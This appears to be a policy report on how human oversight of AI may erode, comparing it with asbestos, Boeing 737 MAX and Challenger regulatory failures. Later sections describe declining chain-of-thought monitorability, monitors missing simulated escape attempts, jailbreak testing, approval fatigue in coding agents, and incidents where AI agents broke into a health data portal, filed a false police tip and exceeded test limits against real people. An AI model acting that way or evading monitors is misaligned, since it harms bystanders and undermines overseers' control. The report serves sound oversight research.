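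The record of probability forecasts strengthens the case for scenarios without probabilities. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI's gold-level olympiad result so unlikely that a ministry planning only for events with a probability above 5% would have ignored it. Scenarios without probabilities keep such outcomes under discussion, and a policy that works in all five futures is useful even if nobody knows which one will occur.

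However, this argument depends on the scenarios covering the right range of futures. It isn't useful to show that a policy would work in a future that can no longer happen, and a team that takes Slow Burn as its mild case will underestimate how capable AI will be even if progress is slow. Scenarios don't have to come true, but they do need replacing when events move outside their range. The first set was replaced more than two years after it was completed, and the second needed revising in one respect within four months.

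### People who sign what they do not understand

In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science describes a gradual loss of human oversight more directly than most government futures work does. In Transformation Economy, AI systems are generally safe and do what their operators want. People still give final approval to major decisions, but they "override AI less and less", and their influence slowly erodes. In Take-Off, people keep a nominal right to sign off decisions but almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. This helps a system that has hidden goals and whose reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check.

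The first case is more useful for a regulator because it can happen without malicious or even faulty AI, but it is also harder to recognise. Suppose the benefits software makes ten mistakes per 100 drafts and the official corrects eight of them. Two years later, the official corrects only one per 100. If the software now makes only one mistake, the official is catching every error, but if it makes five, the official is missing four. Counting overrides can't distinguish these situations, and the scenario does not provide a measure that would.

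In Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the five scenarios, people stay involved in most tasks, but many workers lose their own skills and struggle when the software fails. Even if a ministry got the future it wanted, its human reviewers could therefore lose the ability to review.

### Stress-testing and backcasting

Stress-testing means taking a proposed policy through each scenario in turn. In the Government Office for Science's version, officials fill in a grid. For each future they ask what would help or hinder the policy, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or change now. The following illustration tests a rule that an official must sign every benefit decision:

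| Scenario | How the rule fares | What the ministry could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Fairly well, since AI still needs regular human help | Keep enough trained officials |
| Open Frontier | Attackers may tamper with the software behind the drafts | Inspect the software as well as the letters |
| Augmented Growth | Officials lose the skill to judge a claim unaided | Have them decide some claims without AI |
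| Transformation Economy | Officials override the software less and less | Plant errors and count how many they catch |
| Take-Off | Officials approve drafts they barely understand | Keep another way to pay claimants if the system has to stop |

The official signs every letter in all five futures, so a ministry that monitored only compliance with the rule couldn't tell them apart. The exercise is useful because it shows several ways the rule could fail, but it can't show which is most likely. Its quality also depends on who fills in the grid, since a team that wrote the rule may be slow to imagine officials who stop reading the letters.

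Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works backwards to the present. The ministry might decide that in 2030 its officials should catch nine out of ten errors planted in their drafts. It would then need independent checks in every office by 2029, money and staff for them by 2028, and a trial in a few offices in 2027, so it would have to start designing the trial now. The team then separates the steps it controls, such as the trial, from those it can only influence, such as whether the supplier allows planted errors in its software. Working backwards makes it harder to assume that present arrangements will last.

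The same method can start from a future people want to avoid and produce a list of warning signs. This seems the better way to apply it to erosion of oversight. The office tells departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, but leaves them to choose the measures. The Ministry of Defence did attach watchpoints to its pathways, though many of the watchpoints were vague.

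### The health department's version

The office says departments have used its scenarios widely. It describes only one case in detail, the Department of Health and Social Care's adaptation of them for hospitals and social care.

The department stopped treating AI's capability as uncertain and assumed that it would be high. It kept four other uncertainties and reinterpreted them for its own field. Access, for example, became a question of whether the health service could deploy AI at scale and whom it would depend on if it did. The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined them under the same headings, including readiness, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete,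 analysed the transcripts for common themes, and revised the scenarios.

Assuming high AI capability looks wise after the autumn of 2026, and it meant the department did not rely on the two scenarios that events have undermined. But none of the headings in the published account covers whether doctors and regulators could still check and correct an AI system's decisions. Under security, the department asked whether governance could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness", which treats oversight partly as a burden. The account also names no decision that the exercise changed so, as with the earlier Foresight projects, it is easier to show that the work was used than that it had an effect.

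### Scenarios without British policy

Both sets of scenarios deliberately leave out any new intervention by the UK government, an approach the Government Office for Science calls "policy off". If a scenario already included a new AI regulator, officials could not use it to test whether a regulator would help.

Because the scenarios leave out all policy, they omit harmful government decisions as well as helpful ones. No British minister in the ten scenarios cuts an inspectorate's budget, exempts a favoured supplier or postpones a law. The office repeatedly warns of what may happen if the government does nothing, so government appears only as a possible source of protection. The scenarios can help a department consider what a new safeguard would add, but they do not prompt it to consider what would happen if the government weakened an existing one.

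Britain's decision not to sign the joint principles of the 2025 global AI summit falls into this gap, because a scenario writer following the Government Office for Science's rule could not have included it. The United States was the only other country that declined to sign, as the office notes in its evidence on international cooperation. Whether Britain's decision weakened oversight is debatable, since a statement of principles is not a means of inspection.

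The office also applies the rule unevenly. The scenarios allow some helpful British decisions and some reckless foreign ones, but no reckless British ones. In Augmented Growth, Britain's closest intelligence allies and the European Union agree on safety standards, presumably with Britain. Public services also adopt AI and improve greatly, which could hardly happen without decisions by ministers. The rule doesn't limit foreign governments, and in Take-Off the American authorities and companies dismiss safety concerns because they fear losing a race with China.

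The office commissioned workshops on the 2023 scenarios with 32 members of the public in three places. The organisers reminded participants that the scenarios assumed no new rules, but participants still judged the AI "Wild West" scenario somewhat plausible "if government doesn't regulate AI development well". They saw poor regulation as one of the things that could go wrong, a possibility the scenarios had left out.

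The office's third exercise, which tests plans against shocks, comes closest to filling the gap. One type of shock is the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. The office gives a technical example, in which checks on AI systems fail because nobody can test a very general system in every possible use. A department could use the same exercise to ask what would happen if the Treasury halved a regulator's inspection staff in 2028.

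A more thorough remedy would be to write each scenario twice, once with safeguards at their present strength and once after the government has relaxed them. Comparing the two versions of Transformation Economy, for instance, would show how much depends on somebody outside the ministry checking its decisions. That would make ten short narratives, which is still manageable. The greater difficulty is probably political. The office advises ministers, and if it published an account of ministers dismantling a safeguard, journalists would ask whether the government planned to do so. A body that answers to Parliament could write the second version more easily.

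## Past cases of ignored warnings and weakened regulators

The Government Office for Science's scenarios leave out governments that weaken their own safeguards, but regulators have lost control of dangerous technologies before. Those cases can show whether anyone could have noticed the decline in time to reverse it.

### A century between warning and action

The best-known collection of ignored warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), published by the European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to the European Union. Its 14 case studies cover hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. Specialists in each hazard dated the first warning, traced how the authorities responded and described the costs. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency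 asked them to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight.

Effective action usually came many years or decades after a warning, and sometimes more than a century after, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*. The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898, and Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999. However, the length of this gap depends on which warning counts as the first. The 1898 warning concerned injury from dust, and researchers did not identify the link with lung cancer until 1955, 44 years before the ban.

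Authorities acted much faster on a drug, a pesticide and an industrial chemical. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) describes how each was promptly regulated after four to seven people developed a very rare cancer or a reduced sperm count. Such harm is distinctive and easy to trace. A loss of oversight causes no rare disease, so authorities would probably respond to it slowly, as they did in the slow cases.

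Harremoës and colleagues think a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. But some regulators also lacked information because they had not tried to get it. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 and reassured the public partly by saying that cows did not pass it to their calves. They did not begin a study to test this until 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass it on. The makers of leaded petrol controlled nearly all research on its safety from 1925 until the 1970s, which left health authorities dependent on the industry they were supposed to check.

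The collection can't show how often early warnings are right. Its editors chose hazards that they already knew to be serious, and after almost any disaster somebody can find an earlier document that predicted it. Calculating a success rate would require every equally credible warning from 1898, including those about things that turned out to be harmless. The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), has a similar problem. Its subjects came from the advice of its editors, its scientific committee and an academy of occupational health scientists, and its invited authors had already studied their cases extensively. Five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe authorities taking precautions under uncertainty.

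### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency knew about this objection. For the first volume, it asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that it considered suitable. For the second, it published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner systematically searched the literature for such cases and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions, then compared each with the current scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies.

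In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several possible harms, or attempts to reduce one risk that could have created another. Only four were false alarms: a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, the American swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and the reluctance of American regulators to allow food irradiation.

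The swine flu vaccination program under President Ford shows that responding to a false alarm can do harm. After an outbreak among twelve soldiers, one of whom died, Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated and the vaccine led to some deaths, but the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. This was the kind of cheap, reversible response that Collingridge recommended, but officials feared that they could not distribute the vaccine fast enough if they waited.

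The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the four false alarms found among 88 cases don't show how often warnings prove false. The 88 cases are complaints about overreaction, mostly from a few books, and nobody counted the warnings from which they came. A case also counts as a false alarm only if regulators acted and there is at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. The scare linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism was plainly a false alarm and led British parents to refuse the vaccine for their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. If the third of cases that are unsettled all proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the total would rise from four to about 33, or 38%.

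An article that shares the reports' title, *Late lessons from early warnings*, gives two reasons to expect more missed hazards than false alarms: a bias in the methods of the health and environmental sciences, and the dominance of short-term economic and political interests. Both are plausible, especially since a company has more reason to fight a warning about its product than anyone has to promote it, but a ministry can't use them to judge how many of this year's warnings to believe.

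### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Regulators were slow to control asbestos and leaded petrol. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator's own ability to inspect had declined. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots on the first flight counteracted it more than twenty times.

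The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has always relied on manufacturers' engineers for some of its inspections because it could never employ enough of its own. For decades it mostly appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. In 2005 the FAA created a programme that let a company run its own certification unit and choose the unit's members. Boeing's unit began work in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than fifty. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, a law came into force that encouraged the FAA to delegate still more.

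There was a reasonable case for delegation, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and American aviation had become extremely safe as delegation expanded. But Boeing's employees had to represent the public's interest against their employer's. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that House of Representatives investigators called this problem "conflicted representation".

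The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and said that the FAA had fallen under the influence of the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, was also highly critical and found that FAA leaders might have obstructed the Transportation Department Inspector General's later review of the crashes.

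According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. This is close to a classic example of weakened oversight, since the formal rules remained in place and an audit that checked only compliance would have found little wrong.

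### What people could see before October 2018

| Sign | Date | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Government audits criticise the FAA's supervision of companies with delegated powers | 2011 and 2015 | Anyone |
| The Inspector General finds that FAA managers have not always backed staff who tried to hold Boeing to account | 2012 | Senior FAA officials |
| The FAA lets Boeing keep an older system of cockpit alerts that would not meet the rules for a new design | During certification | Boeing and the FAA |
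| Boeing makes MCAS much more powerful and leaves it dependent on one sensor | 2016 | Boeing, and some FAA flight-test staff in part |
| In an internal survey, 39% of responding members of Boeing's certification unit report possible undue pressure | 2016 | Boeing |
| Boeing learns that a warning about disagreeing sensors does not work on most of the new aircraft | 2017 | Boeing |

The signs were early enough to be useful. The second public audit found that the FAA had no effective way to decide how many people it needed for this supervision. It was published 17 months before the FAA certified the aircraft and three years before the first crash.

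Nobody was in a position to put the signs together, though. The most specific ones were inside Boeing, which wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. Managers there dismissed or failed to deal properly with staff concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight's (2020) account of the House investigation. Knowledge was also divided within the FAA. The staff who decided what pilots needed to know agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without knowing that Boeing had made it more powerful. The European Environment Agency calls this "institutional ignorance", meaning that relevant information exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people making the decision.

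The public signs were too general to predict the MAX crashes, though someone who treated delegation as a warning in 2015 would have been right about the FAA's weakness. An audit that criticises a staffing model doesn't show which aircraft is dangerous or when it will crash, and dozens of other companies had certification units without a comparable disaster. The accident statistics were also reassuring. Serious accidents are so rare that a regulator can lose much of its ability to prevent them years before the figures get worse.

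The aircraft was the twelfth model derived from a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, so much of the certification process focused on what had changed. The Inspector General said that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models.

In December 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and despite this forecast it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed three months after the estimate.

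In 2021 the Inspector General reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources after the disaster, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also doubted that the FAA could effectively identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit.

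### How an exception becomes the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar decline inside NASA, which was checking its own work. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) found that engineers at NASA, the US space agency, had gradually come to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals. This is harder to prevent than what many people had assumed, that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. On flights before the disaster, engineers discovered that hot gas was damaging the seals, which the design did not allow. They analysed the damage, made repairs, including adding a heat-resistant putty, and formally accepted the remaining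 risk. The shuttle then came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When later flights returned with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original requirement of no damage.

Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Each exception becomes the standard for judging the next, so people can move a long way from a safety rule without deciding to abandon it. Suppose a benefits office expects its officials to spend five minutes on each AI-drafted decision, then cuts the time by a fifth every year. Each year, reviewers compare the new figure with last year's and see a modest change. After five years, officials have about 1.6 minutes (5 × 0.8⁵), a third of the original time.

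The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals working, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The record of earlier flights contained stronger evidence than they presented. The presidential commission on the disaster later found that the seals had suffered damage on all four flights where they were at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

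(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The pattern became clear only when investigators included the flights where nothing had gone wrong, which is also what the collections of ignored warnings lack.

Vaughan's idea fits the FAA better than it fits Boeing. Years of safe flying followed each extension of delegation and made the next one look reasonable. Vaughan thought NASA's engineers and managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly, whereas the House investigators accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". An outsider could find normalised exceptions by comparing current practice with the original rule, but concealment is harder to detect without whistleblowers. Those who prompted the Senate investigation came forward only after the second crash.

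### Which signs a technology scan would have collected

These histories share four kinds of sign, though not every case has all of them:

| Sign | Examples | Would a scan organised by technology have collected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation to the regulated company | Boeing's certification unit; the petrol industry's control of research on lead | No, because the technology had not changed |
| Unfilled posts or too few specialists | The FAA's shortage of engineers | No |
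| Waived requirements | The MAX's older cockpit alerts; damaged O-rings | Only if a scanner was already watching that part |
| Unheeded staff concerns | FAA staff in 2012; Boeing's engineers; the booster engineers | Perhaps a technical complaint that became public, but not one about pressure from managers |

Someone scanning for new aviation technology in 2015 would probably have written about drones and electric aircraft rather than the 737 MAX, which was an old airframe with new engines. MCAS was not entirely new either, since Boeing had already developed a version for a military aircraft.

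Horizon scanners who started with the regulator could have found the first two signs easily, because the FAA's delegation rules and the audits of its staffing were public. They would have needed help from insiders to find the others. Engineers are unlikely to tell a government scanner about a waived requirement or pressure from a manager unless they can do so confidentially, and the scanner would also need to know the original requirement to recognise how far practice had moved from it. Scanners would face the same difficulties in learning that officials were approving an AI system's decisions without reading them.

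## Signs of weakening AI oversight that can be observed now

Before the Boeing crashes, different people had seen signs of weak supervision but never compared them. Since mid-2025, researchers, companies and governments have published measurements and incident reports on all four ways AI oversight can erode. The evidence is strongest on whether people can monitor AI systems and weakest on public bodies, where it consists mostly of a few incidents.

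### A warning about readable reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use monitors, usually other AI models, to read this text for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. In July 2025 about forty researchers warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that such monitoring might not remain possible for long. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government.

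There is a technical reason to think that the reasoning a language model writes out is informative on hard problems. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces. If a problem needs a longer sequence of steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as people do long multiplication on paper, and a monitor can read what it wrote. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and further training could stop it from doing so.

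Korbak and colleagues described several ways a model's written reasoning could become less useful for oversight. Developers were increasing their use of training that rewards only correct answers, which does nothing to keep the reasoning in clear English. Some might reward reasoning that looks good, or adopt designs in which the model reasons without words. More capable models would also be able to do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers asked developers to measure each model's monitorability, publish the results and consider them before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

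### What testers found in 2026

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts, a literature review and AISI's own analysis. It found that existing oversight methods still largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. Developers did not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of this degradation could go unnoticed.

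The full report gave probabilities. In Taylor's (2026) summary in *Loss of Oversight*, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance that a problem will reach a stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These forecasts are more precise than the 2025 warning, but they will be hard to score because people may not agree on when AI research has been fully automated.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published the results of its pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

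Researchers estimated how long a strong competition student would need for each of a set of mathematics problems, then had AI models answer without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor might therefore have no written working to read on a problem that an older model would have needed to work out in writing.

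This is an indirect measure, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use. AISI also tested monitors directly, in simulations where models tried to leave a restricted environment. A monitor that checked only the models' actions missed a larger share of attempts by recent models than by earlier ones. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and excluded the many runs in which a model refused to try, so its figures do not show how often undetected attempts would occur in practice. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

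Developers have reported the same decline. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant drop for Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how training and design affect two indirect measures of monitorability. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem, which makes the finding more credible.

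### How good was the warning?

The 2025 warning was right about the direction of change, but it can't be given a Brier score because it included no probability or date. Its claim that readable reasoning is fragile would have remained defensible even if nothing had changed by the end of 2026. The warning did better on causes, since OpenAI's later study implicated two that it had listed, training by reward and some changes in design. The case of Astra is less clear. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that the model writes out its reasoning less often but that nobody intended this. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a new technique might have made the model less transparent, which OpenAI disputes.

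The lead time was less than fourteen months measured to Astra's release in September 2026, or about sixteen and a half months measured to AISI's results. That was long enough for laboratories to build tests but probably too short to pass a new law. AISI's own warning in May came only three and a half months before Astra's release.

The paper's warning seems to have affected what developers measure more than what they release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now report on monitorability, as the paper asked. The EU's code of practice makes this reporting part of a filing to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). The paper had also suggested that developers might prefer to go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, but OpenAI still released Astra.

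Joseph Bloom of AISI and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped write both the 2025 paper that gave the warning and their organisations' later studies of whether it came true. They know the subject well, but the test would be stricter if outsiders chose the measures.

The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to write reasoning that is more useful to monitors, even where monitorability has already fallen. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training. If developers adopt the method and it works, the 2025 warning could later look like a false alarm, as the warning about Arctic fishing did after the ban.

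Some safeguards have become stronger over the same period. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round the rules that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. These safeguards help control what users can get from a model, but they don't show what the model is doing, so they don't make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

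### Doctors who rely on AI

Experiments on over-reliance usually give people advice that contains deliberate mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and a randomly chosen half received advice with errors in three of the cases. That half scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other doctors, so the course did not fully protect them from the bad advice.

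The trial was small, and although it shows that trained people can follow bad advice, it does not show how often they do so at work, where a doctor can examine the patient or ask a colleague.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that relying on AI can weaken people's ability to work without it. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors find growths in the bowel, and compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

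The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. If the software was responsible, the loss of skill appeared within months, early enough for a hospital to respond. But a hospital would notice the loss only if it kept records of work done without AI, and a hospital that used the software for every patient would have no such records.

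### Agents that act without approval

Coding agents provide much better data on how people check AI systems in everyday use, because the developer can record every request for permission. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn these requests off.

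According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from at least about 25 minutes of uninterrupted work in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so an average would not have shown the change.

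Anthropic interpreted the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but accepted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using it before their 750th session. That would raise the rate among those who remain even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

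Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* connects this with users stepping in when something seems unusual. That would be a sensible way to supervise a reliable agent, but users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to stop one, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention.

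People who approve each action an AI takes may not be paying much attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

The 97% approval rate can't show how common approval fatigue is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user rejects 30, which gives an approval rate of 97%. A careful user could catch all ten dangerous requests, while a user who rejected 30 at random would usually catch none, since the expected number is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3.

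Anthropic tested whether people would notice a disguised dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, whereas "auto mode", in which software decides whether each of the agent's actions is safe, caught it 89% of the time. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers can leave it running for longer, so an independent team should repeat the test. Auto mode also did better in the company's figures from ordinary use, but users who chose it may have been doing different work from those who did not.

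In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. This may well have made those users safer, but a further rise in unapproved actions would now be weak evidence about users' trust, because many of them will never have chosen the setting. The protection also now depends on AI checking AI, so the decline in monitorability matters more. There may be little alternative for the busiest agents. Mills quotes a researcher who investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model as saying that agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

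### Justified trust and neglect look the same

A simple calculation shows why less checking is so hard to interpret. Checking an action is worth the effort if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that the reviewer would notice, L is the cost of the harm and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one benefit decision in a thousand is seriously wrong, a wrong decision costs £10,000, the official catches 80% of them, and each check costs £1. Checking prevents an average of £8 of harm per decision, so it is clearly worthwhile.

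If better software reduces the error rate to one in 20,000, checking prevents only 40p of harm and the ministry can reasonably stop. If the software stays the same but the tired official catches only 5% of errors, checking prevents 50p of harm. Checking looks like a waste of money in both cases, but the software's errors cost an average of 50p per decision in the first and £10 in the second.

A manager who sees only that checks rarely find anything can't tell these cases apart, and counts of overrides have the same limitation. Measuring p requires carefully rechecking a sample of decisions, and measuring q requires planting errors, such as Anthropic's disguised command.

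### Authorities that learn late

Public bodies can't investigate or correct a system if nobody tells them what it has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

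In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police objected that the tip took two months to detect and report, according to Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam.

Delays like these can have different causes. A company that takes two months to notice what its agent has done, then reports it the next day, needs better monitoring. If the company notices at once and says nothing for two months, the problem is its unwillingness to report or the lack of a rule requiring it to. An authority would need the dates of the event, the discovery and the report to tell these cases apart.

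Two incidents can't establish a trend. Because nobody knows how many incidents companies never discovered or reported, a year with no reported incidents might be more worrying than a year with twenty. Better reporting would raise the count for a time, as old cases came to light.

Testers can also lose control of agents. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how it tightened the agents' internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. The incident exposed a weakness in a public body that Britain relies on for oversight, but AISI disclosed the weakness and corrected it within about two months.

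### Britain's measures of October 2026

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced several measures, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, added more on 30 November. Most were still plans:

| Measure | Stage in autumn 2026 |
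|---|---|
| AISI tests of the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Under way |
| A government response to serious incidents involving AI agents | In development |
| Reporting of near misses | Under consideration |
| Independent verification of developers' claims | To be explored |
| Reporting of serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours | In a bill before Parliament |
| £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services | Announced in the Budget |

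AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, which increases the state's ability to examine AI. But Narayan also said that the government had spent recent weeks working with laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release, which suggests that continued access had been in some doubt. AISI could lose much of its value if companies stopped giving it their newest models in time, even if it kept all its staff. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published the same day, acknowledged that AI's progress had outpaced several oversight practices. AISI offered to help developers improve these practices but did not seek to impose requirements.

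*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments usually prepare for. The planned incident response addresses this problem, but a three-month delay like the Australian one would make the response team almost useless.

The 24-hour rule might not prevent that delay. It covers cyberattacks on essential services such as health, energy and water, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises only a review of whether to extend it to government services. Operators also can't report an attack until they know about it. A rule for AI incidents would need to bind developers as well, since they may find out first.

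The November measures followed a letter in which AISI told Burnham that it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI the next day. This is unusually direct evidence of a warning reaching someone with the power to act, although the committee has yet to show that it will change anything.

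Other governments have disclosed less. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI in August 2026 but decided not to publish it. Keeping some tests secret can be justified, since developers might otherwise prepare for them. But secrecy also makes it hard for Congress's auditors or the public to tell from the framework whether the government has later lowered its standards. Meanwhile, international cooperation has grown. In May and June, AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety.

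### Postponed duties and contested state laws

Changes in the law are the easiest signs to put a date on, because governments usually announce them in advance. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions the danger that these people will rely too heavily on the system's output. Software that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits counts as high-risk, so the law covers cases such as an official having to review 300 AI-written drafts a day.

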